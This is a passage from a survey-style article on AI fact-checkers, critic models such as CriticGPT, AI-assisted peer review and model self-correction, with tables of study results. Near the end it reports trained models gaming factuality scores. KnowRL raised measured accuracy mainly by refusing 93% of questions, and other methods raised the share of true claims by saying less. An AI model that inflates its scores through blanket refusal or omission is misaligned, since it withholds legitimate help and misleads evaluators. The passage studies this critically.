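| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| The model had the complete evidence and the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

The columns are not fully comparable. For AVeriTeC, evidence counts as complete with the small stores if it includes all of the annotators' answers, but with the full collections it needs only one passage from every cited page.

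With the small stores, the checker's most common error was abstaining when the evidence was sufficient. It returned "not enough information" on 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted, although the model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model itself abstained on 15 of those 33. For instance, it did not infer that a film described as science fiction is not a horror film. The annotators accepted that inference, but abstaining is defensible, since a film can be both.

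In the other 18 cases, the program's validation rules overturned the model's definite verdict. These rules replace a verdict with "not enough information" if the rest of the model's reply does not back it up. For example, one claim was that Labor Day cannot honor workers' contributions. The model's reasoning correctly refuted this, but its verdict field read "supported", so a rule changed the verdict to "not enough information". Another rule, meant for claims about what somebody said, treated "states" as a verb in "35% of revenue goes to states." That rule blocked ten verdicts, seven of which were right. Overall, the rules lowered accuracy on AVeriTeC from 71% to 65%, one point below the score for answering "refuted" every time.

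With the full collections, almost all of the drop on Wikipedia claims came from claims labeled "not enough information". The small stores often held nothing on the subject of these claims, which made abstaining easy. When it searched all of Wikipedia, the checker found related pages and usually gave a definite verdict, so its correct abstentions fell from 49 of 65 to 14. Pavlíček and colleagues did not examine whether the evidence supported those verdicts, so some of the labels may be wrong. On AVeriTeC, all the cited pages were available for only 39 claims, and the model received all of them for only six.

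Extra searching did not recover the loss. The team tried a method that checks for missing information after each search, one that plans questions in advance, and an agent that chooses its own searches. Compared with a single search, the agent scored 4 points higher on FEVER, 5 lower on FEVER 2.0 and 6 higher on AVeriTeC, while making 8 to 11 model calls per claim instead of one. These differences are within the variation between runs, since 32 of the 293 verdicts changed when the team repeated the single-search run. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent was 1.5 points less accurate than a single search (95% confidence interval from 5.2 points lower to 2.1 higher). In a more controlled repeat of the main test, the method that checks for missing information gained 1 to 4 points.

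Testing a 9-billion-parameter model can show that these failures occur and that overall accuracy hides them, but not how often they occur in the strongest models or that extra searching is generally useless. A larger model may plan better and write better queries. Also, unlike Zheng and colleagues, Pavlíček and colleagues did not train their model to search. A fourth search method lost 14 to 23 points with the small stores, partly because the model often failed to complete the method's many steps in the required form.

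Failures in judging are less specific to small models. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models with 9 to 122 billion parameters the same passages, and all ten sometimes abstained on claims that the annotators had decided. The smallest model did this on 17 of 215 claims, the fewest of the ten, and the largest did it on 28. Eight of the ten also gave verdicts that contradicted their own reading of the passages. But the team did not check whether the passages contained all the evidence, so some abstentions may have been right.

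### Which claims count

A checker's score also depends on which claims the testers include and how much weight they give each one. FActScore counts every fact equally, so an error in the direct answer lowers the score as much as an error in an aside. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) examined what equal weighting hides. They collected 1,913 claims from AI answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Professional annotators labeled each claim's accuracy and its importance to the question. For "Is it free to call an ambulance in Japan?", the false claim that a call normally incurs a fee is a main claim, while a remark about possible charges at the hospital is supplementary.

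Only a quarter of the claims were main claims, and all six models judged them less accurately than supplementary ones, by 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points. The gap was statistically significant for three of the models. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 74.6%, just ahead of GPT-5.1 at 74.1%, but on main claims it scored 67.0% to GPT-5.1's 70.7%. Weighting the two types of claim equally would put GPT-5.1 narrowly ahead, by 72.7% to 72.0%.

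The evidence that testers supply matters even more. Niwa and colleagues scored models by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each type of verdict equal weight. The models scored between 0.69 and 0.77 when given the exact passage that the annotators had relied on, but between 0.46 and 0.71 when they had to find it among excerpts from up to ten pages. A test that supplies the right passage would therefore make these models look about equally good.

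Showing the models the question and the full answer along with the claim hardly affected GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, but it sharply lowered the scores of the four small open models. One of them, LLM-jp-4, went from accepting 54% of claims to 93%, even though its instructions were to judge only the claim. It apparently treated the rest of the answer as evidence for the claim.

The answers to 46% of the questions can change over time, so each label in the collection holds for a stated date, usually the day the team gathered the evidence. Giving the six models this date significantly changed the scores of three of them.

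## AI critiques that help reviewers find errors

A *critic* is a model that writes critiques. If a reviewer stopped at the blueberries and the critic tells them to look again at the raspberries, they can confirm the error in a minute. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) rely on this advantage in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They give the example of computer code, where confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it.

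A mistaken critique can take time to dismiss if it sounds expert. For example, a critic might object, "The article measured ascorbate, not vitamin C, so it does not support the claim." Ascorbate is vitamin C, but a reviewer who doesn't know this has to look it up before rejecting the objection. Some errors in an answer are also hard for a critic to point out. If the answer leaves out something important, there is no faulty passage to quote, and if an error is spread over several paragraphs, each of them may look fine. A critic may also miss an error, so a lack of objections is only weak evidence that the answer is correct.

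### Training a critic

Saunders and colleagues trained their critic to imitate critiques written by people. For each critique, a person read a passage and a short summary of some aspect of it, then wrote down what was wrong with the summary. The model also learned to predict whether a person would find a critique valid and helpful, so it could rank its own critiques.

Imitation depends on people who can find the flaws themselves. To train CriticGPT, a critic of computer code built on GPT-4, OpenAI had people create the flaws instead. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes the method. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written and described it as if they had caught it in a review. They were supposed to use only bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The same contractors then ranked several critiques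 of the altered code. They could easily tell which critiques had caught the bug because they knew where it was. The team used the rankings to train the critic with RLHF. When the team left out the planted bugs, contractors agreed less often on which critique was better, and the resulting critics were much worse.

Developers can also train a critic with automatic rewards, but choosing what to reward is hard. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) notes that such training usually checks only whether the critic's final judgment of the answer was correct. A critique that rejects a wrong answer for a mistaken reason then gets the same reward as a sound one. *Critique-RL* (2025) tested rewards based on whether another model's answer improved after the critique. Depending on the reward formula, the critic either left too many errors uncorrected or led the other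 model to change correct answers.

### Early results on summaries and code

In the 2022 experiment, reviewers listed every flaw they could find in summaries of long passages. They listed about 50% more when they were shown up to eight of the model's critiques. They might have been accepting bad suggestions, so the researchers also asked people to write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect. Reviewers found that flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' critiques valid, against 73% for unassisted reviewers. Help raised the number of valid critiques per summary from 0.62 to 0.96.

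The largest increases were in minor flaws and in complaints about omissions from the summary. The critic could compare the summary with the full passage, which makes omissions much easier to spot than in an answer with no source attached. Added value can mean beating people alone, beating the AI alone, or beating both. The experiment showed that people with the critic's help beat people alone, but it didn't test the critic alone, so it can't show whether people improved on the critic's list.

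McAleese and colleagues compared critiques written by people alone, by CriticGPT alone, and by people using CriticGPT. The people were contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python, who spent about 50 minutes on each review. Those using CriticGPT started from its critique and could delete, edit or add comments. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who had written them. The table gives the results for bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself and that an earlier reviewer had caught.

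| Author of the critique | Preferred to a critique by an unaided person | Coverage of serious problems | Invented or trivial problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | (baseline) | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | 62.8% | Higher | Most |
| Person with CriticGPT | 60.4% | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

The percentages measure which critique contractors preferred, not the share of bugs caught. The bugs that people had planted were harder to spot, and CriticGPT caught substantially more of them than the contractors did.

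People with CriticGPT clearly did better than people alone. They did not catch more errors than CriticGPT alone, and the small difference in preference between the two is within the margin of error. But they raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone did at the same level of coverage, whatever its settings. Whether this counts as complementarity depends on how much false alarms matter.

None of these comparisons measured whether reviewers reached more accurate verdicts. In a separate experiment, contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspect the bugs were too hard for the critic. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution, while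 the critic wrote only one critique of each solution. Newer models might do better, but the result shows that a critic can fail on difficult problems, where reviewers most need help.

OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who read its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating fell substantially in only 6%. The difference is probably due in part to CriticGPT picking out the weaker answers, which is useful in itself. But some contractors may have believed problems that CriticGPT invented, and *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that people sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing them.

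### Catching more errors and raising more false alarms

Throughout the CriticGPT project, critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug but also more likely to include an invented or trivial one. The system generates 28 candidate critiques for each answer and selects the one with the highest sum of the reward model's score and a bonus for each passage of code the critique comments on. The team could adjust the tradeoff by changing the size of the bonus, since a larger bonus favors longer critiques that make more claims. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best training data for ChatGPT, because testing each one would have meant repeating the whole data collection.

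OpenAI's later code reviewer had to settle the question in practice, because programmers ignore a tool that keeps raising false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula for the value of showing a comment. If *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, its value is

*p* × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm).

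Suppose that catching a serious bug now saves 120 minutes of later work, that checking the comment takes 10 minutes, and that a false alarm wastes another 20. The comment is worth showing if *p* is above 21%. For a minor bug that would take only 15 minutes to deal with later, *p* has to be above 86%. The formula also applies to factual claims, where checking often takes up the most time. If it takes an hour to check an objection about quantum chemistry, the threshold for a serious error rises from 21% to 57%.

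Trębacz and colleagues tuned their deployed AI code reviewer to miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. During training, they accept more false alarms to catch more bugs, because an automatic check that rejects some good code does little harm there. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the deployed reviewer's comments. This is only a rough guide to how many comments were correct, because people may ignore a valid comment or act on a mistaken one.

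Better information can reduce both missed errors and false alarms. When the team let GPT-5 read the whole code repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change.

### Planted errors in scientific papers

Researchers need material with known errors to measure how many errors a critic catches. Recchia and colleagues assembled FindTheFlaws for this purpose. Its five datasets contain long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or marked what was wrong with it, so researchers can check whether a critic found the specific error. However, the location of an error is often ambiguous, even when both the flawed answer and the right one are known. Recchia and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models already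 matched or exceeded the team's conservative estimates of expert performance on most of the datasets.

Scientific papers are longer and harder to check. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and some by deleting key information. The first set of errors was too easy for leading models, so Litvak made them subtler. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) and about having reported all measures, and no system flagged their absence. Unlike the critic of 2022, these systems had no original to compare with the altered text, so finding omissions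 required knowledge of what such a paper should contain.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 caught 71 planted errors but made 512 comments on the ten papers, and the other comments could be about real flaws in the original papers, minor issues or problems that don't exist. The eleven systems together made 3,641 comments. Many must be duplicates, but somebody would still have to sort through them to find the 93 planted errors the systems caught. Litvak also used an AI judge to match comments to planted errors and only spot-checked the results.

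*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested a checker that used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and again to remove false alarms. The researchers examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263 (83.2%). But when they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers, the checker caught only 60%. It seems to have had a more cautious setting than Litvak's systems, although the papers and errors are too different for a direct comparison. The 83.2% may also be somewhat high for typical papers, since the sample included only papers in which the checker had reported a potentially substantive mistake.

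*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI review systems on errors planted in papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics. The best system, OpenAIReview, caught 71.6% of the errors, and six models together caught 83.3%. OpenAIReview reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of definitions, equations and claims, which should help it find errors that depend on distant parts of the text. With GPT-5.5, it caught 83.3% of false claims, compared with 67.0% when the same model read the paper with a single prompt. For small changes to formulas, the detection rate rose only from 45.8% to 47.3%.

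The team also offered the public a version of OpenAIReview that ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Users voted on only 2.5% of its comments, liking 407 and disliking 283. An AI judge attributed 38.5% of the dislikes to false alarms, the most common reason, and another 17.3% to trivial complaints.

### AI critics alongside expert reviewers

A pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, provides some evidence from real use of what a critic adds to the work of experts, which tests with planted errors can't show. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 submitted papers received one clearly labeled AI review in addition to at least two human ones. The system examined different aspects of a paper in separate stages, drafted a review, criticized its own draft and revised it.

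In a survey, 46.6% of the responding reviewers and committee members agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% reported that it had changed their evaluation of the paper. Respondents rated the AI reviews as better than human ones at identifying technical errors, but also as somewhat more likely to contain technical errors themselves. The survey was voluntary and measured opinions, and because every paper received an AI review, there is no comparison group to show whether the reviews led to better decisions.

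The AAAI system caught 64% of 783 planted errors, while a single prompt to the same kind of model caught 43%. Editing can also leave out errors that an earlier stage caught. Of the planted errors about a paper's significance, the stage devoted to that subject caught 53%, but the final review included only 45%.

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 expert scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They treated neither the human nor the AI reviews as the standard. They also identified the best and worst human reviewers for each paper.

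| Author of the review | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. Only GPT-5.2's lead on the combined measure is statistically significant. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit and typically made seven. Kim and colleagues think this limit put the AI at a disadvantage, but it may have helped by making the models leave out their weaker points.

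About 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct. Nearly half of the unmatched criticisms, or about one in eight of all AI criticisms, were correct, significant and well supported. An editor who read both kinds of review would therefore learn something new, which shows the potential for complementarity. However, the study did not test whether human reviewers would have made better judgments after reading the AI's criticisms, so it does not pass any of the three tests.

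When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 85.8% of the time. Causes of the AI's mistakes included limited knowledge of a subfield's methods, losing track of material across long papers and supplementary files, and treating minor issues as serious.

### From papers to AI answers

These studies make it likely that critics can also find errors in AI answers that reviewers would miss, but the catch rates from the studies don't carry over directly. A planted error in a paper often contradicts something else in the paper, such as a table or an earlier definition. The strawberry sentence contradicts nothing around it, so a critic needs outside evidence or accurate recall to flag it. Recall is sometimes enough. The checker that Bianchi and colleagues built could not search the web, yet it flagged a paper that overstated the size of a known dataset a hundredfold.

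Errors that people plant may also differ from those that models make, and a critic trained on planted errors can learn to overlook types that were rarely planted, as CriticGPT did with many types of bug. Some evidence suggests that AI-written material is harder to check. When Trębacz and colleagues reduced the computation available to their code reviewer, its ability to find known bugs fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. However, most chatbot answers are far shorter than a scientific paper, which leaves less room for errors that depend on distant passages.

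The largest difference is the reader's expertise. The scientists in the study of *Nature* papers worked in the relevant subfields and could usually tell good objections from bad ones. Ordinary reviewers of chatbot answers often lack this knowledge, so the same 14% rate of mistaken criticisms could do more damage.

### Checking the critiques

A second checker could examine a critique before the reviewer acts on it. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for peer-review comments, which looks for factual errors about the paper, such as a complaint that an experiment is missing when the paper reports it. One real comment was that a method was hard to reproduce because its developers had tested it only on Gopher, a model that was not publicly available. In fact, the paper also reported results for OPT-6B, using publicly available material.

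PremiseCheck first has a language model rewrite the comment as one to six explicit premises, such as "The paper tests the method only on Gopher." This model doesn't see the paper, so the step takes little compute. A second model, which needs much less compute, then estimates whether each premise can be checked against the paper alone or depends on general knowledge. It also reads the paper and estimates the probability that each premise is true. The comment's score is the lowest of these probabilities, because one false premise makes the comment factually wrong.

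Song and colleagues tested PremiseCheck on 9,267 comments about 217 papers, with labels based on expert judgments. They measured how often a randomly chosen faulty comment received a lower score than a randomly chosen correct one. PremiseCheck reached 63.0% on reviews of language-processing papers, 68.7% on machine learning and 67.5% on natural science. GPT-5.5, which read the whole paper for each comment, reached 63.2%, 66.9% and 67.8% at about twice the cost. Both did only modestly better than the 50% expected by chance.

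Many of PremiseCheck's false alarms came from the rewriting step, when a premise added to or blurred what the reviewer had written. Some of its apparent misses may not be real misses, because the researchers traced 40% of those they examined in the language-processing reviews to questionable labels.

Most of PremiseCheck's warnings are wrong because factual errors are rare. Only 4.8% of the comments on language-processing papers contained one. Errors were two to three times as common among the 5% of comments that PremiseCheck rated most suspicious, so roughly 10 to 14% of its warnings were right. The system is more useful for deciding which comments to read first. When Song and colleagues had it score all the comments in a review together, a person who read the three most suspicious comments on each paper would have found an error in 40% of the papers that had one, compared with 29% when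 GPT-5.5 was used in the same way.

PremiseCheck also leaves out errors of judgment, such as treating a trivial issue as serious. In the natural-science data from the study by Kim and colleagues, only 2.5% of all comments contained a factual error about the paper, although the scientists had judged 14 to 18% of the AI criticisms incorrect. Applying the method to critiques of chatbot answers would be even harder. The objection about ascorbate, for example, rests on a false premise about chemistry, which a checker could not detect by reading the chatbot's answer.

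## From finding an error to correcting it

To correct an answer, a model has to detect that something is wrong, locate the false claim and replace it with a true one. A checker might correctly reject the strawberry sentence and then rewrite it to say that strawberries have "about as much vitamin C as blueberries." The rewrite drops the false claim about raspberries but makes the true claim about blueberries false. A checker that locates the error exactly can still get the replacement wrong, for instance by writing "ten times as much as raspberries." *CECOR* (2026) notes that failing to locate the error often ruins the whole correction, and that errors are harder to isolate in claims that combine several facts.

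*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured these abilities separately on 500 multi-step grade-school math problems. Li collected each model's wrong solutions and asked the model whether each one was correct. In separate trials, the model tried to correct each solution, either without help or with its own guess about which step was wrong.

| Model | Wrong answers | Errors detected | Errors corrected | Errors corrected with the model's guess at the location |
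|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |

GPT-3.5 detected most of its errors but corrected only about a quarter of them. Claude 3 Haiku corrected more errors than it detected, probably because it solved some problems again and got them right. The guesses about where errors were located made two of the models worse, perhaps because the guesses often pointed to the wrong step. Li suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors that are harder to correct, but DeepSeek-Chat's 30 errors are too few to show this. The 95% confidence interval for its correction rate is 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models.

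Li tested only wrong answers, so a model that called every solution wrong would have had a perfect detection score. The experiment also can't show how many right answers the models would have changed to wrong ones.

### The break-even error rate

Let *e* be the share of claims that are false before correction, *g* the share of false claims that the corrector makes true, and *b* the share of true claims that it makes false. Out of all claims, the corrector fixes *e* × *g* and breaks (1 − *e*) × *b*. It therefore raises accuracy only if

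*e* × *g* > (1 − *e*) × *b*,

which is the same as *e* > *b* / (*g* + *b*). A corrector that fixes 60% of false claims and breaks 3% of true ones has a break-even error rate of 4.8%.

| False claims per 100 before correction | Fixed | Broken | False claims per 100 after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 | 2.1 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.85 | 4.85 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.94 | 3.74 |

The same corrector halves the error rate of a poor chatbot, barely changes that of a good one and nearly doubles that of a very good one. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that accuracy has an upper limit if the rates at which the corrector fixes wrong claims and spoils right ones stay constant from round to round. In this example, running the corrector repeatedly moves the error rate toward 4.8%, whether it starts higher or lower.

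As models become more accurate, correctors have to be more careful with true claims. If only 1% of a chatbot's claims are false, a corrector that fixes 60% of the false claims must break fewer than 0.6% of the true ones to reduce the total number of errors. The remaining errors may also be harder to fix, which would lower *g*, the share of false claims the corrector fixes, and make this limit even stricter.

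Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, applied the same condition to 29 open models that revised their own answers without new evidence. Llama-3.1-8B, working on math problems, and Llama-3.1-70B, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, each fixed 35% of their wrong answers. The 8B model's accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points even though it changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, because only 17.4% of its answers had been right. The 70B model changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, but 89% of its answers had been right, so its accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

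*MatSciBench* (2025) found a similar pattern when five models revised their answers to materials science questions. The models worsened 342 answers and improved 233, and accuracy fell more on easy questions than on hard ones. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticized something correct.

One remedy is to revise only when the checker finds a specific false claim. Elicit's *Factored Verification* tested this with 2023 models on summaries of scientific papers. When GPT-4 criticized and revised its own summary as a whole, the number of unsupported claims rose by 37%. When a model checked each claim separately and revised the summary only if it found an error, the number fell by an average of 35% across three models.

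If the corrector rewrites only rejected claims, the relevant *e* is the error rate among those claims, which is much higher than the rate among all claims. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims that the automatic checker VeriScore had judged. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A corrector that rewrote every rejected claim would rewrite about one true claim for every two false ones. A 65% error rate is still far above most break-even rates, although the corrector may easily make the true claims false, since the checker has already failed to find good evidence for them.

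A developer can also train a small classifier to decide whether to ask for a revision, based on features such as the model's confidence in its first answer. In Zhang's experiments, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the classifier selected raised it to 86.0%. But on a causal reasoning task, revising every answer would have raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while with the classifier it stayed at 56.1%. Zhang describes these comparisons as exploratory.

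### Why models miss their own errors

A model may leave an error standing because it doesn't know better, or because it fails to use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. For example, the question might be what 1 + 1 is, followed by "The answer is 3." Tsui then measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer, and defined the *blind spot* as

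1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

A model that corrects 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%, because its correction rate is 65% lower for its own errors. The average blind spot across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge to correct their errors.

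Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, in which example conversations rarely show a speaker noticing and fixing a mistake. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models, which learn from long worked solutions that often revise earlier steps, had little or no blind spot.

Tsui inserted the errors in these tests on purpose, and many were mistakes the models would not have made themselves. When Tsui took errors that models had actually made and presented them as somebody else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8%. A developer therefore probably can't fix most of a model's errors just by presenting its answers to it as somebody else's. For most of the errors the models missed, they may not have known the right answer. A different model may know it, unless it makes the same mistake.

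Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, also found that presentation matters, but less for the final answer. They took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and showed it again as a message from a user, a tool or a stored memory. The models explicitly rejected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often in the settings with a significant effect. Their final answers did not become more accurate, because they had often reached the right answer without mentioning the error when it appeared as their own reasoning. Every version of the test included an instruction to check the reasoning, which may have prompted this silent correction.

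The way a request is framed can also keep a model from correcting an error. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) reports that models reliably correct a false claim shown on its own, but often leave it uncorrected when it is part of a request to do something else. For example, a model asked to shorten an answer may keep the answer's errors.

### Correcting from outside evidence

A second look may help only because it brings new information. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, tested this with small tables in which one entry was missing. Qwen3-32B could look up the entry and was instructed not to guess, but in 33 of 512 answers it drew a definite conclusion without looking it up. Bronder continued the conversation from immediately after each of these answers in three ways, with tool replies that differed by a single character. When the reply contradicted the conclusion, the model withdrew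 it in all 33 cases. The model always kept its conclusion when the reply supported it or contained no information.

The tasks were artificial, and the evidence always settled the question, whereas web search results often don't. *FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) tested correction under more realistic conditions. The system uses retrieved evidence to estimate the probability that each claim is true. A model then rewrites the answer using a list of the doubtful claims and the evidence against the false ones. The paper compared this with asking the model to correct the answer from its own knowledge.

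The table shows the change in the share of supported claims, divided by the average of the shares before and after correction. A positive number means the corrected answers had a higher share of supported claims.

| Model | Biographies, own knowledge | Biographies, FactCorrector | History answers, own knowledge | History answers, FactCorrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | +0.27 | +0.46 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
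| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.23 | +0.44 | 0.00 | +0.04 |
| Granite-4.0-small | −0.03 | +0.26 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.28 | +0.40 | −0.49 | 0.00 |

Outside evidence helped every model on the biographies. On the history answers, about 89% of the claims were already supported, and even FactCorrector gained almost nothing, as expected from the break-even condition. The comparison favors FactCorrector, though. It keeps a rewrite only if an automatic score improves, and the team used the same scoring method to evaluate the results, so a large loss was very unlikely.

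The team's human evaluation is therefore more informative. In 30 answers to everyday questions, FactCorrector fixed 67.4% of the false claims but failed to preserve 27.7% of the true ones. The answers contained an average of 2.3 false and 4.4 true claims, so the system fixed about 1.6 claims per answer and lost about 1.2. Some of the lost claims may be missing from the new version, which does less harm than making them false, but this is still a large loss for an answer that was mostly right.

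Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also gave the correctors 100 true claims, along with supporting and conflicting evidence. According to an AI judge, three models using FactCorrector preserved the meaning of 60 to 87 of them. The same models working from their own knowledge preserved 17 to 30.

### Why some studies are more favorable

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion after testing correction methods on seven sets of questions about general knowledge, science, math and code. Most methods raised average accuracy. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, a method called Reflexion lowered accuracy by 11.2 points without outside tools and raised it by 7.2 points with them. But outside evidence was not always necessary, since on the same questions Self-Refine, which relies on the model's own criticism, gained as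 much as RARR, which searches for evidence and edits unsupported claims.

Tie and colleagues also measured both rates in the break-even condition for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes and answers questions to test its draft, it fixed 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones. With RARR, it fixed 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%. At these rates, Chain-of-Verification improves accuracy only if more than about 16% of the original answers are wrong, and RARR only if more than about 9% are.

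The difficulty of the questions therefore explains much of the optimism. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 68% wrong on the first attempt. With the rates measured on that set, Chain-of-Verification would add about 19 points. On HotpotQA, where the model got only 12% wrong, Chain-of-Verification would add about 0.2 points and RARR about 2.

Some of the gains on GPQA may not be corrections. The average first-attempt score across models was 18.6%, but GPQA questions normally come with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. If the team kept the options, many first answers may have been in a form that the scoring program could not parse. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) shows that when a readable revision follows an unreadable first answer, the program counts a correction even if the model gave the same answer both times. In that paper, changing the prompts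 to fix such problems made revision appear helpful instead of harmful.

Results also depend on how easily a model can check its answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their solutions to logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. On hard reasoning and expert knowledge questions, models changed up to 13.25% of all answers from right to wrong. Correcting facts from memory is closer to answering these questions, because a model can check a puzzle solution against the rules but can't check a remembered date that way.

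Newer models may gain less from a separate round of correction because they already check their work while reasoning. Stav and colleagues found only small gains for Gemini 3 Pro on hard reasoning questions, and Tie and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 stayed close to its original accuracy on most tasks.

### Fewer errors or fewer claims

Developers can also train a model to make fewer errors in the first place. The usual measure of success is the share of claims that are true, but a model can raise this share by making fewer claims. If an answer contains seven true and three false claims, deleting the three false claims and four of the true ones raises the share from 70% to 100%. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that tests of revision methods also report how much of the supported content the revision keeps.

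Amatya and colleagues compared five training methods on one small model and found no significant overall gain. The results varied more when they tested the methods in their original setups. The best result came from FactAlign, which trains a model on its own answers, labeled as desirable or undesirable. The published FactAlign model made 19% fewer unsupported claims than the model it was based on and 6% more supported ones, so it did not improve by saying less. When Amatya and colleagues trained a smaller model with the same method but without part of the original data mixture, its score fell.

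FLAME trains a model to prefer the more factual of its own answers. In a replication, the model's biographies scored 2.6 points higher than those of a conventionally trained model, compared with a published gain of 5.6 points. The model also became less helpful, contrary to the original claim, although the replication team had to replace some unreleased parts of the method.

The published KnowRL model improved mainly by refusing to answer. Its training gives 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal, so refusing scores higher on average whenever the model's chance of being right is below two-thirds. On 500 short factual questions, refusals rose from 10% to 93%, and the number of right answers fell from nine to two. The model's accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% only because the score leaves out refusals.

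FAITH, which rewards the model according to an estimate of what it knows, had a similar problem in the comparison on the same small model. Its biographies had the highest share of supported claims, 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained model, but they contained an average of only 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12 for the untrained model. In the team's shortened training run, FactGRPO also reduced the number of supported claims per biography, from 12.1 to 10.9, while raising their share by only 1.1 percentage points.

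## Splitting the checking between people and AI

A router has to assign each claim to the AI or a person before anyone knows which of them will be right. It usually does this based on the AI's confidence, so the AI gives the final verdict on claims where its confidence is high, and people judge the rest.

### Confidence from repeated checks

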